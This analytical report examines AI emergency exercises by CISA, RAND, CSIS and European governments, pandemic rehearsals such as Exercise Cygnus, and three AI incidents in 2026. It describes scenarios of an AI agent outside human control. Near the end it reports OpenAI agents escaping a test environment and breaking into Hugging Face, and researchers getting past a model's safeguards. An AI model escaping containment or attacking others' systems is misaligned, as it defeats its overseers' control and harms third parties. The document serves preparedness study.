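A company can easily check its players' confidence by asking each of them, before the first inject, to write down how long it would take to cut off a suspicious transfer. If most write ten minutes and the group takes 115, the difference belongs on the first page of the report. Asking again after the session shows whether the players have revised their estimates.

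Repeating an exercise can show whether an improvement lasts. A three-hour session with eight players, a facilitator and an evaluator takes 30 working hours, and four sessions take 120. Preparation is extra, and CISA allows at least three months for it. Reusing a scenario lets players learn the answers or hear them from colleagues, but changing it makes the results harder to compare. The company can test the same decision with a different story, for example by having an engineer disconnect a customer's account instead of a storage location. Half an hour with three people may be enough to test a single decision.

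## What past AI exercises have found

Since 2024, government agencies and research organisations have published results from more than 30 exercises on AI emergencies. In nearly all of them, the players acted as ministers or senior officials, and no AI company had to show how it would respond. The closest to an exception were two exercises that CISA held with AI companies in 2024.

### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

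Microsoft hosted the first exercise in Reston, Virginia, in June, using the scenario described earlier of an attack on an e-mail agent. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco in September. The players in September included operators of critical infrastructure who were bringing AI into their systems. About 150 specialists from government, industry and partner countries took part in the two exercises, according to CISA.

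Among other things, CISA wanted to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and to find weaknesses in their plans. These aims come close to testing a developer's incident response. But CISA does not appear to have published an after-action report from either exercise, so outsiders can't tell what it learned about any company's plan. The most concrete result came from Clayton Romans, an associate director at the agency, who told Axios that the June exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the companies, and the companies whom to contact in government. This result is modest, but it can be checked by calling the contacts.

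According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice to American water utilities, the June scenario document contains injects, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes" for its three modules. Trainers routinely write down in advance what they hope players will discuss, and this makes the scenario easy to reuse, which the notice encourages utilities to do. It also makes the results weaker as evidence. If people who have come to talk about information sharing agree that they need more of it, their agreement doesn't show whether a lack of information was the main problem.

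CISA published its 33-page *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. It includes a checklist for companies that want to report an incident or vulnerability. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the checklist covers a description of the problem, how it came to light, and which AI systems and users it affects. CISA wants its partners to share information "early and often" because the root cause of a security problem in an AI system can be hard to identify. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with the information it receives.

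An engineer who notices an odd transfer could complete most of this checklist straight away, because she knows what happened and how she found out. She can fill in the affected systems later. The checklist is less suitable for a developer whose tests have revealed a dangerous capability. That developer may have no incident or vulnerability to describe, because nobody has attacked the company and no user has been harmed.

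The playbook is also voluntary. CISA states that it creates no requirements and leaves existing legal obligations unchanged. A company therefore still has to decide whether reporting is worth the risk, a difficulty Joseph Lucas raised about the June exercise. The legal position has also become less certain. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an article about a later exercise, American companies that share cyber threat information rely on protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress has increasingly kept in force through short-term extensions.

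CISA promised to update the playbook regularly but does not appear to have published a revised edition. No developer appears to have mentioned using it during the incidents of 2026, though companies may have followed it privately, since a report to CISA need not become public. The playbook probably needs revising, because CISA wrote it before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

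### RAND's simulated National Security Council

RAND has published the largest series of AI exercises, called "Day After AGI". Many people define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

In Robot Insurgency, the scenario with the unexplained cyberattack, the preferred response depended on whether players blamed China or an AI agent, as mentioned earlier. They also considered terrorists:

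| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall a move in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
| An AI agent outside human control | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

Smith and colleagues report that the players considered mobilising against China and cooperating with it to be mutually exclusive. A government that is sending forces towards the Taiwan Strait can hardly ask Beijing for close cooperation on the same day. If the United States mobilised against China when the real threat was a rogue agent, it would therefore waste effort and also drive away the partner it needed.

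Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options. That label is too generous, because isolating a data centre also cuts off its legitimate users, and the players expected emergency measures to have significant economic and social side effects that they could not estimate.

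In every run, players asked whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and how it could shut down only the riskiest ones. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers whole industries, so it is little help in choosing between individual facilities such as pumping stations.

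The doubts about a shutdown deserve more weight than most of the other results because the participants in the fourth run, all current or former officials, shared them. If only analysts had doubted whether the government can switch off a factory's robots, someone in a department where they had never worked might have known.

Smith and colleagues usually record how many of their four groups raised a point. All four wanted a channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue agent. All four also wanted to counterattack in the second turn but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what civilians should do, but neither reached a decision. Some players wanted the public to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed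 to recover.

Only one group said that an agent this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks as well. If that group was right, the others' plans to coordinate with companies and allies would have failed as soon as they tried to make contact. The number of groups that mention a problem is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

The players wanted to be able to examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly, assess the threat and trace its owner. Many observed that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies, and they were unsure whether the government should build its own team or borrow one. This is the most relevant result for developers, who could prepare for a request to lend staff by deciding which specialists they would send, who would cover their normal work, and what the specialists could disclose about the developer's models.

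*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, about 12 in each. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

Some players thought AI was a "force multiplier" that made an existing danger worse, while others saw a new kind of danger. They also debated whether to restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model would not stop a virus that was already spreading, but it might slow down groups that did not yet have a virus. This gives developers a reason to consider withdrawing a model even after the harm has occurred.

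The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Such a system would be just as useful in a natural pandemic, so the government could justify paying for it without settling any argument about AI. But the result is less informative about AI than the name of the series suggests, because a fictional pandemic tends to make people ask for earlier warning, whatever caused the outbreak.

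Two other scenarios deal with competition between the United States and China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players had to judge an American company's claim to have reached AGI while China pursued a $200 billion programme with the same goal. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a faster and more aggressive response. The seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* begin with a Chinese influence campaign that exploits anger about AI and job losses, and end with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond.

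### Cabinet meetings in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch ran three sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and published the results in July 2026. Between 15 and 20 senior officials in each country played members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had supported with money and publicity. In the second turn, a rival published an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download.

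The officials had not agreed on when a wave of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, according to RAND. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

The officials depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about the model's risks. The developer chose what to share, and the officials had no independent way to check it. They thought governments could use public funding and procurement to demand more information. But public funding also made it harder to restrict FlowGPT, because doing so would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. A government that wants to use its money as leverage should therefore write a right to information into the contract before ministers praise the company in public.

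Once the rival model appeared, the officials turned to measures that did not depend on either developer, such as protecting critical systems. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

On public communication, the officials preferred giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning or saying nothing. This supports the order suggested for the weight-theft exercise, in which hospitals and software makers get technical details before the public statement. However, these were officials' views about what would help, and no hospital was there to say whether it could have acted on the advice.

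### What the smaller exercises add

A smaller exercise, at a Washington symposium in April 2025, began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of an AI system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then a report that China might have achieved AGI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants representing bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government struggled to verify the intelligence and decide on a proportionate response.

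A developer would presumably have known much better than the CIA whether it had lost control. The published account doesn't mention anyone playing the developer, so we can learn about how governments handle rumours from a company, but not how quickly the company could give them the facts.

NATO officials had trouble coordinating in an exercise on AI-enabled hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation. An observer quoted by FDD (2026), an American think tank, said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants were in Poland and others joined remotely from their home countries, and they found it hard to synchronise their responses across time zones. An exercise held in one room would not reveal this problem, which a developer with offices in California and London could easily have too.

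In May 2026, executives from 14 technology companies joined a US Army exercise with Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks and adapts to the defences faster than people can respond. Afterwards, the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked whether humans should be less involved in decisions in wartime than in peacetime, according to Breaking Defense (2026). AI developers face a similar question when they consider letting software automatically cut off a suspicious transfer. But the companies took part to help defend the Army, and the scenario did not start with a failure of their own.

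In spring 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, organised a full-day exercise. Participants considered several ways AI might develop, rather than a single emergency. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging of these scenarios, and describes its findings as preliminary. The game Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) discuss, also focuses on forecasting and learning, and neither exercise is designed to find out who would respond when an incident is reported.

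ISIS Malaysia (2026) reports on a cyber exercise with the country's security sector. The institute wanted to know whether agencies would recognise their responsibilities in a crisis or be hindered by bureaucracy. The exercise covered cybersecurity in general, but most of the agencies involved would probably also have to deal with an AI-enabled attack.

### A game against an artificial Beijing

In July 2026, the think tank CSIS ran an exercise on a cyber conflict between the United States and China, set during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

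Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten possible targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, then added attacks on logistics software. Its last move targeted the data that planners use to forecast demand and route cargo.

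CSIS concludes that every defensive choice revealed the Americans' priorities and let the attacker move towards whatever they had left unprotected. This is plausible, but it also follows from the rules. Suppose each side had 40 tokens and Beijing could see where the Americans had put theirs. However the Americans arranged them, at least one of the ten targets would have four tokens or fewer, and Beijing could win it with seven. If the Americans put four on every target, Beijing could win five targets with 35 tokens.

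Red Kraken's move from ports to planning data is more interesting because the rules didn't require it. CSIS considers the agent effective at imitating Beijing, but no Chinese officials took part, so nobody could say whether a real planner would have made the same choice. The agent's moves may instead reflect its training records, which cover only detected operations.

### Comparing the findings

Four problems come up in more than one exercise or have particular relevance to developers:

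| Finding | Where it came up | What the players did or said | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed escalation threshold | European cabinet sessions | Officials debated whether they faced a crisis | Nobody has compared groups with and without a threshold |
| Slow or uncertain attribution | Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | Players chose a response according to the suspected attacker, or struggled to choose in time | The organisers wrote scenarios in which the attacker was hard to identify |
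| Dependence on a developer's own information | European cabinet sessions, Two Moonshots | Players could not check a company's claims | The companies were fictional |
| No prepared plan | Robot Insurgency, the Washington symposium | Players wanted a plan, and one said that none existed | Players may not know about existing plans |

Exercises outside AI also support the finding about attribution. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes mock US cabinet meetings about cyberattacks by other states. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. They were least sure when one security company blamed Russia with high confidence and another blamed politically motivated hackers. This is better evidence than a single scenario provides because the level of uncertainty varied between games, but the games also differed in other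 ways, including the suspected country.

Uncertainty can also make players more aggressive. In Robot Insurgency, players who feared further attacks but did not know what was coming leaned towards more aggressive measures. A government could therefore hesitate to accuse anyone while shutting down far more of its own infrastructure than necessary. A developer with usage logs might be able to help with both problems by telling officials whether its model was involved and what else the attackers had asked it to do.

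Attribution matters less for a developer's first decisions. In the weight-theft exercise, the engineer should cut the connection whether the intruder works for a criminal gang or a state. The thief's identity matters later, for example when the company estimates how soon someone will have enough chips to run the model. Developers who take their priorities from exercises for governments may spend too much of their first hour on attribution.

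The word "threshold" also covers different decisions. The European officials needed to know when criminal attacks became a national emergency. Players in Viral Uplift discussed thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and those in the mock cabinet meetings kept asking whether the country was at war. A developer needs thresholds for waking an executive or restricting a model, and must apply them long before a cabinet meets. None of the published exercises tested that kind of threshold.

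### Which findings the organisers wrote into the scenario

RAND's synopsis of the first turn of Robot Insurgency describes a government that struggles to attribute the attack and considers shutting down digital systems. Players discussed both, but the scenario had prompted them to, and an organiser who withholds the attacker's name cannot count players' uncertainty as a finding. RAND did learn how far the players' preferred responses differed, and that the players considered them incompatible. The organisers had some influence on this result too, because they gave players a prepared set of possible actions.

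Smith and colleagues propose testing this finding in future runs, where they may give players the ability to trace the attack rapidly, or better-protected infrastructure. If groups that can trace the attack choose a suitable response much sooner, difficulty with attribution was holding the others back. If they still argue about what to shut down and who has authority to order it, money for tracing attacks might do more good elsewhere.

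The same approach would work for the European sessions. One group could play the scenario unchanged, while another gets a written rule that, for example, attacks on three hospitals within 24 hours count as a national crisis. The organisers could then see whether the second group started responding earlier. They should also include a case that falls just short of the rule, such as attacks on two hospitals and a power station, to see whether the rule delays officials who would otherwise have acted. Three sessions would provide only suggestive evidence, but they would address the question more directly than another discussion of whether thresholds are desirable.

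The finding about dependence on a developer's information is harder to judge. RAND's organisers invented FlowGPT's developer, so they decided how much it would disclose. Two Moonshots also centred on a company's claim that players could not easily verify. But events outside the exercises support this finding better than the others. OpenAI based its first warning about Astra on its own tests and expert assessments. The plan was for government agencies to test the model too, so the dependence need not be complete. A country without a capable testing institute would be much closer to the position of the fictional cabinets.

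*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise in government and continued wargaming. The second recommendation deserves less weight as confirmation that exercises are worthwhile, because RAND, which published the report, runs such games. CSIS also followed its game by urging Congress to fund more games with AI opponents. The advice may be right, but an organisation that sells or raises money for exercises is seldom the best judge of how many are needed.

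### Observations and opinions

The claim that nobody has a plan is the weakest of the four. After the Washington exercise, an attendee named Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. It also seemed impossible to him to develop one that would cover every possible threat. He could be right about what governments have prepared, but he was giving an opinion after an afternoon's exercise that didn't involve searching government files, and some plans may be classified.

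RAND's method has a related weakness, because few people would answer "none" when asked which playbooks they wish they had. The players' requests are more useful as a list of topics to look into, starting with whether each one already has a plan.

RAND also interprets what players say before reporting it. In the Robot Insurgency runs, notetakers recorded explicit requests as well as capabilities and playbooks that the discussion seemed to imply. RAND analysts later reviewed the notes and identified the judgements that decisions had depended on. This can reveal something that no player noticed, but it can also lead analysts to report a passing remark as a "capability need". Readers could judge such cases more easily if the reports marked which needs the players had named and which the analysts had inferred.

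Behaviour that an evaluator saw during the session is usually better evidence. The European officials spent time arguing about whether they had a crisis, and the NATO teams had trouble synchronising their work. Neither result depends on the players' knowledge of secret plans or their ability to predict what would help. Timings would make this evidence better still. A hypothetical record that "officials debated for 35 of the first 50 minutes" would let the next organisers see whether anything had changed, but RAND's summary gives no such figures.

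Readers also see only some of the results. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run "hundreds" of simulations. Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Two Moonshots and Societal Warfare account for 27 of them, which is fewer than one in seven even if "hundreds" means only 200. Governments and companies may have asked for confidentiality in the other sessions, and the unpublished results could well be more revealing, because people speak more freely about weaknesses when they don't expect a report.

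### Who was missing from the room

What an exercise can find depends partly on who is absent. RAND concludes from the Societal Warfare games that American state and local officials may face an attack first and lack clear communication with federal agencies. The players it mentions are former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. The former federal officials may know this problem well from experience, but they would see it from Washington. A state governor's security adviser might raise a different problem, such as repeated requests from federal agencies for the same information.

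RAND lists no AI company staff among the players in Robot Insurgency either. When the players considered a rapid partnership with AI laboratories, nobody from a laboratory was there to tell them whether its specialists had security clearances or whether its lawyers would let them examine a competitor's model. The Chinese government was also absent, though every group wanted its cooperation.

Of the exercises described here, only CISA's two sessions set out to examine how companies respond to an incident, and CISA has not published how any company did. The results therefore include almost nothing on whether a developer could stop the theft of its weights, decide how to act on a doubtful test result or withdraw a model that hospitals use. Developers may know this from private exercises, such as the ones OpenAI says it holds.

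A small change to the European scenario would help close this gap. Staff from a real developer could play the company behind FlowGPT and receive a file of 20 facts about the model, some of them embarrassing. The officials would get only what the company chose to disclose. An evaluator could then count how many facts reached the cabinet, how long each took and who had held it back. If the cabinet received 12 facts in two hours, but the one it needed to protect the hospitals was among the other eight, both sides would have a specific problem to fix.

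Agreeing to this would be risky for a developer, because officials might remember its behaviour when they next wrote a law. The organisers could reduce the risk by staffing the fictional developer with people from several companies, but then nobody would be following their own company's playbook. For a company that wants to test its playbook, a better compromise is to play under its real procedures and let the evaluator publish only the number of facts and the delays.

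## Whether rehearsal improves the response to a real emergency

The British and American governments both rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19, so investigators could later compare the exercises with a real response. Nobody has been able to make that comparison for an AI exercise, which makes the pandemic record the best place to start.

### Exercise Cygnus and what followed

Exercise Cygnus, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, was a command post exercise, a kind of functional exercise in which participants stay at their usual workplaces where possible and communicate by phone and e-mail in real time. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The organisers set the scenario in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would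 affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine that was not yet available.

Public Health England considered the command structures sound but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. In the scenario, local services could not keep up with the number of deaths or the demand for hospital and social care. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted the care system could support them. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff's memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that knowledge was already disappearing.

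The report listed 22 lessons, and in March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on them. The board produced a draft emergency bill and made some progress on managing excess deaths. It did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, later testified that the board's existence had reassured him.

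By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. One of these, the first of the main recommendations, was to produce a single description of who does what in a pandemic. A government progress table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists this work as paused because of Brexit preparations. The Inquiry does not accept this as a full explanation, because the board was already going to miss its deadline.

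### The wrong emergency and the unused finding

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls it a fundamental flaw that Exercise Cygnus covered only influenza and a single scenario. Because the exercise began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, nobody practised stopping the virus at the start. No British exercise before 2020 tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

A better scenario might have exposed these gaps, but it would not have helped with social care. Cygnus had already revealed that problem, which would arise in any pandemic that filled the hospitals, and the government had known about it for more than three years.

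Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, was closer to the real emergency. In its scenario, an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. This was much smaller than a pandemic, but the participants raised some of the right questions. They asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed whether isolation should be voluntary.

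The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and no one completed either document. Writing a name and a date beside each action, as in the improvement plan described earlier, would have taken almost no work compared with holding the exercise.

The Inquiry recommends that a "red team" of outside experts challenge the plans for an exercise, to avoid rehearsing the wrong emergency. It also recommends that governments publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, to make correct findings harder to ignore. The association that represents English and Welsh councils did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

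According to the Inquiry, the country would have been far better prepared if it had had a better system of exercises and acted on the results. This judgement is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, and some of the necessary preparations were expensive. An exercise can show that hospitals have too few beds, but ministers still have to decide whether to pay for more.

### Crimson Contagion and Pegasus

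The US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's draft after-action report, which The New York Times published in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. It also warned of shortages of protective equipment that American manufacturers could not quickly make up.

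Both problems returned within months. The scenario involved a different virus, but this mattered little because a mask shortage is much the same in either pandemic. Time was a bigger obstacle, since the draft was dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. Officials could not have built factories in that time, but they could have agreed on who would lead. In March 2020, in the middle of the response, the government transferred the lead from the health department to FEMA.

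Britain's next large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, avoided some of the flaws of Cygnus. Its scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Three exercise days in September and October 2025 covered the virus's emergence and attempts to contain it and limit the damage. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a further phase on recovery would follow that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

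The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy: building our capabilities* already draws on early results and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. According to National Health Executive, a trade publication, the new strategy includes a draft bill covering all kinds of pandemic and better services for mass testing and contact tracing, which no earlier exercise had tested.

The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026 and does not appear to have come out by early December. Live participation in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so the Inquiry's three-month limit would have required a report on them by early February 2026. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that the government accepts three months as an aim but says publication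 may take up to 12.

There are reasons to delay the report until the recovery phase is over, and using early findings at once is more valuable than publishing them neatly. But until the report appears, outsiders cannot check whether the strategy leaves out anything important. After Cygnus, the readiness board's work plan omitted three issues that ministers had raised only two months earlier, including whether to keep non-essential workers at home.

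### What studies of real responses have found

Researchers can rarely study whether an exercise helped in a later emergency, because few exercises are soon followed by a similar one. One exception is the Manchester Arena attack of 22 May 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people and left 116 needing hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had taken part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop with about 400 imaginary casualties, and Exercise Socrates, an operational exercise simulating a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport.

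Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not:

| Staff's own assessment | Took part | Did not take part | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well their training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| How effective their own response was | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
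| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.49 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. Of the 18 comparisons, only the rating of personal training showed a clear difference. One of 18 might well fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by chance, but this rating's p-value of 0.001 is also below a stricter limit of 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Staff who had taken part in exercises therefore probably felt better trained, but they did not rate their performance much higher than the others did.

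The exercises may have made less difference than participants believed. But the comparison could hide a real benefit, because interviewees said colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended. If a nurse who had practised told three others what to do, all four might give themselves similar ratings.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they claim "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, because their study relied on staff's own accounts and did not compare patients' outcomes. Some of the researchers worked in the department of Public Health England that ran such exercises.

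The 21 interviews provide better evidence because they describe specific decisions, which a researcher could in principle check against hospital records. One interviewee kept operating-theatre space free for patients with head injuries, as they had learned to do in Socrates. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply in the weeks after the exercise. Managers also used a new, unfinished plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, and one interviewee said managers would not have used it without the results of Socrates.

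The Manchester exercises had an advantage over Cygnus because the scenario was close to the real attack, staff fixed some of the problems within weeks, and they still remembered what they had practised. One interviewee, who had panicked for a few minutes before finding a card with instructions, was unsure whether the response would have been as good six months after the exercise.

The survey had too few respondents, and the groups were too different, to show that a tabletop exercise is half as effective as an operational one. Only 5 of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise, said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with 24 of 28 for Socrates, the operational exercise. But the difference was much smaller among the eight who attended both, three of whom credited Elsa and five Socrates. Elsa was also aimed mainly at commanders, while most respondents had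 hands-on roles.

### How much rests on participants' opinions

The Kirkpatrick model, common in health education, separates four possible effects of training: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently and whether results improved. Most research on exercises covers the first two.

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025), a rapid review, covered 15 articles, 10 of which each described and evaluated a single exercise. One of the more thorough studies evaluated an online tabletop about emergencies involving children. It used independent observers and surveyed participants again after one and six months. Unless a real emergency happened in the meantime, even this study could show only what people remembered and thought.

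*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (2020) reviews a tabletop programme after which 90% of those tested got full marks for knowledge. A test is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but this one may have been too easy, since almost everyone got full marks. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) reports that nobody knows whether the methods of assessing exercises are effective, because there is too little research.

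Research on cybersecurity exercises is weaker still, since the evaluations that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed consisted largely of discussions and feedback afterwards.

Security companies publish figures that suggest a larger benefit. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* of 2022 put the average cost of a breach at $3.26 million for organisations with an incident response team and a regularly tested plan, and at $5.92 million for those with neither. The $2.66 million difference includes the effect of having a team, so it doesn't isolate the value of testing the plan. Organisations that can afford both probably also have better backups and monitoring. IBM sells incident response services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

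An AI developer could run a better study than a hospital can, because its engineers receive alerts all the time. Suppose it chose 20 of its 40 on-call engineers at random for a short exercise on suspicious transfers, then sent all 40 an unannounced test alert two months later. If 18 of those who had practised cut the connection in time and 10 of the others did, a difference this large would occur about 1.4% of the time if the exercise had no effect. The engineers might tell one another about the exercise, which would shrink the measured difference. No developer appears to have published such a study.

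### Three AI incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and announced the link the next day. METR, which investigated the attack independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

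Exercises had already identified slow attribution as a problem. Attribution was also slow in this case, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew who was responsible, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's account of the summer's events. This supports the advice to practise containment without waiting to identify the attacker.

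The published exercises had largely missed the possibility that a developer might not know what its own agents had done. In the European cabinet sessions, the fictional developer knew more than it told the officials. In July, the company under attack had evidence of the intrusion when the developer had not yet recognised its own part in it. The break-in exercise described earlier, which opens with an outsider's e-mail, could cover this if the evaluator also measured how long it took anyone to suggest checking the developer's own test logs.

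An AI incident on 18 June involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

The number of days alone does not show what went wrong. If the developer took 80 days to notice the access, it needed better monitoring, and practising a phone call would not have helped much. If it noticed within two days, someone spent the other 78 deciding whether to report it or whom to tell. Tabletop exercises are well suited to exposing the second kind of delay.

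Wasil and colleagues had described both problems in 2024, as failures of detection and escalation. Officials in the European exercises had also worried about depending on a developer for information. However, exercises for governments usually begin when officials learn of the emergency, so they omit the period before that, which lasted 84 days in Australia. These exercises also tend to involve the developer's home government. A developer could meet California's 15-day deadline, which covers reports to the state, without telling the Australian government. In a useful inject, the affected system would belong to a country where the company has no office, and the lawyer would have to find the right contact.

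The third incident began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Spencer Fane reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same. In an open letter, over 80 executives from the security industry argued that the danger had been exaggerated. The government withdrew the restrictions almost 20 days later. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and had agreed to give the government access to future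 models before release. The filter shows that the safeguards had a weakness, but it doesn't show that a complete shutdown was necessary.

The lack of an agreed threshold, which had delayed the European officials, was also evident in the American response. On 3 August five senators asked the administration what standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. But the government acted before settling that question. Exercises built around delay as the main danger can leave out the harm of acting too fast on disputed evidence.

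Exercises had also covered little of what a government order would require in practice. In a tabletop exercise, the company could have learned within minutes that it could not separate foreign users from American ones. But it would have had to build identity checks beforehand to keep the models available to some customers. Customers had no notice, so the substitutes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would have been useful regardless of who ordered the shutdown.

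No one appears to have said publicly that a rehearsal helped in any of the three incidents. This is weak evidence against rehearsals, because companies seldom mention them. Hugging Face's staff, for example, may have practised for an intrusion. But without such a report, none of the incidents can yet serve as an AI equivalent of Manchester.

### Learning from real incidents

A sceptic could argue that companies and governments learn more from real incidents than from exercises. South Korea's experience supports this view. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, it built up laboratories and isolation facilities, and it responded quickly to Covid-19 in January 2020. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak but did not finish the briefing paper on South Korea. A real emergency gives people a reason to spend money, and it includes problems that no exercise designer would have foreseen.

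AI developers have also changed their practices after incidents. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, described earlier, about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Staff could have come up with the same rule in a tabletop exercise, but managers might have been less willing to accept the interruptions after an imaginary attack.

However, people can draw the wrong lesson from a mild incident. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was less severe than Britain had expected, and much of its stockpiled equipment and vaccine went unused. An official review praised the response but warned that a worse pandemic would probably have overwhelmed health staff sooner. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the experience gave governments a false sense of security to some extent. The AI incidents of 2026 could also leave companies overconfident, since Hugging Face began containing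 the intrusion with its own staff. A company that plans only for a repeat of that attack may not be ready for one that shuts down a hospital.

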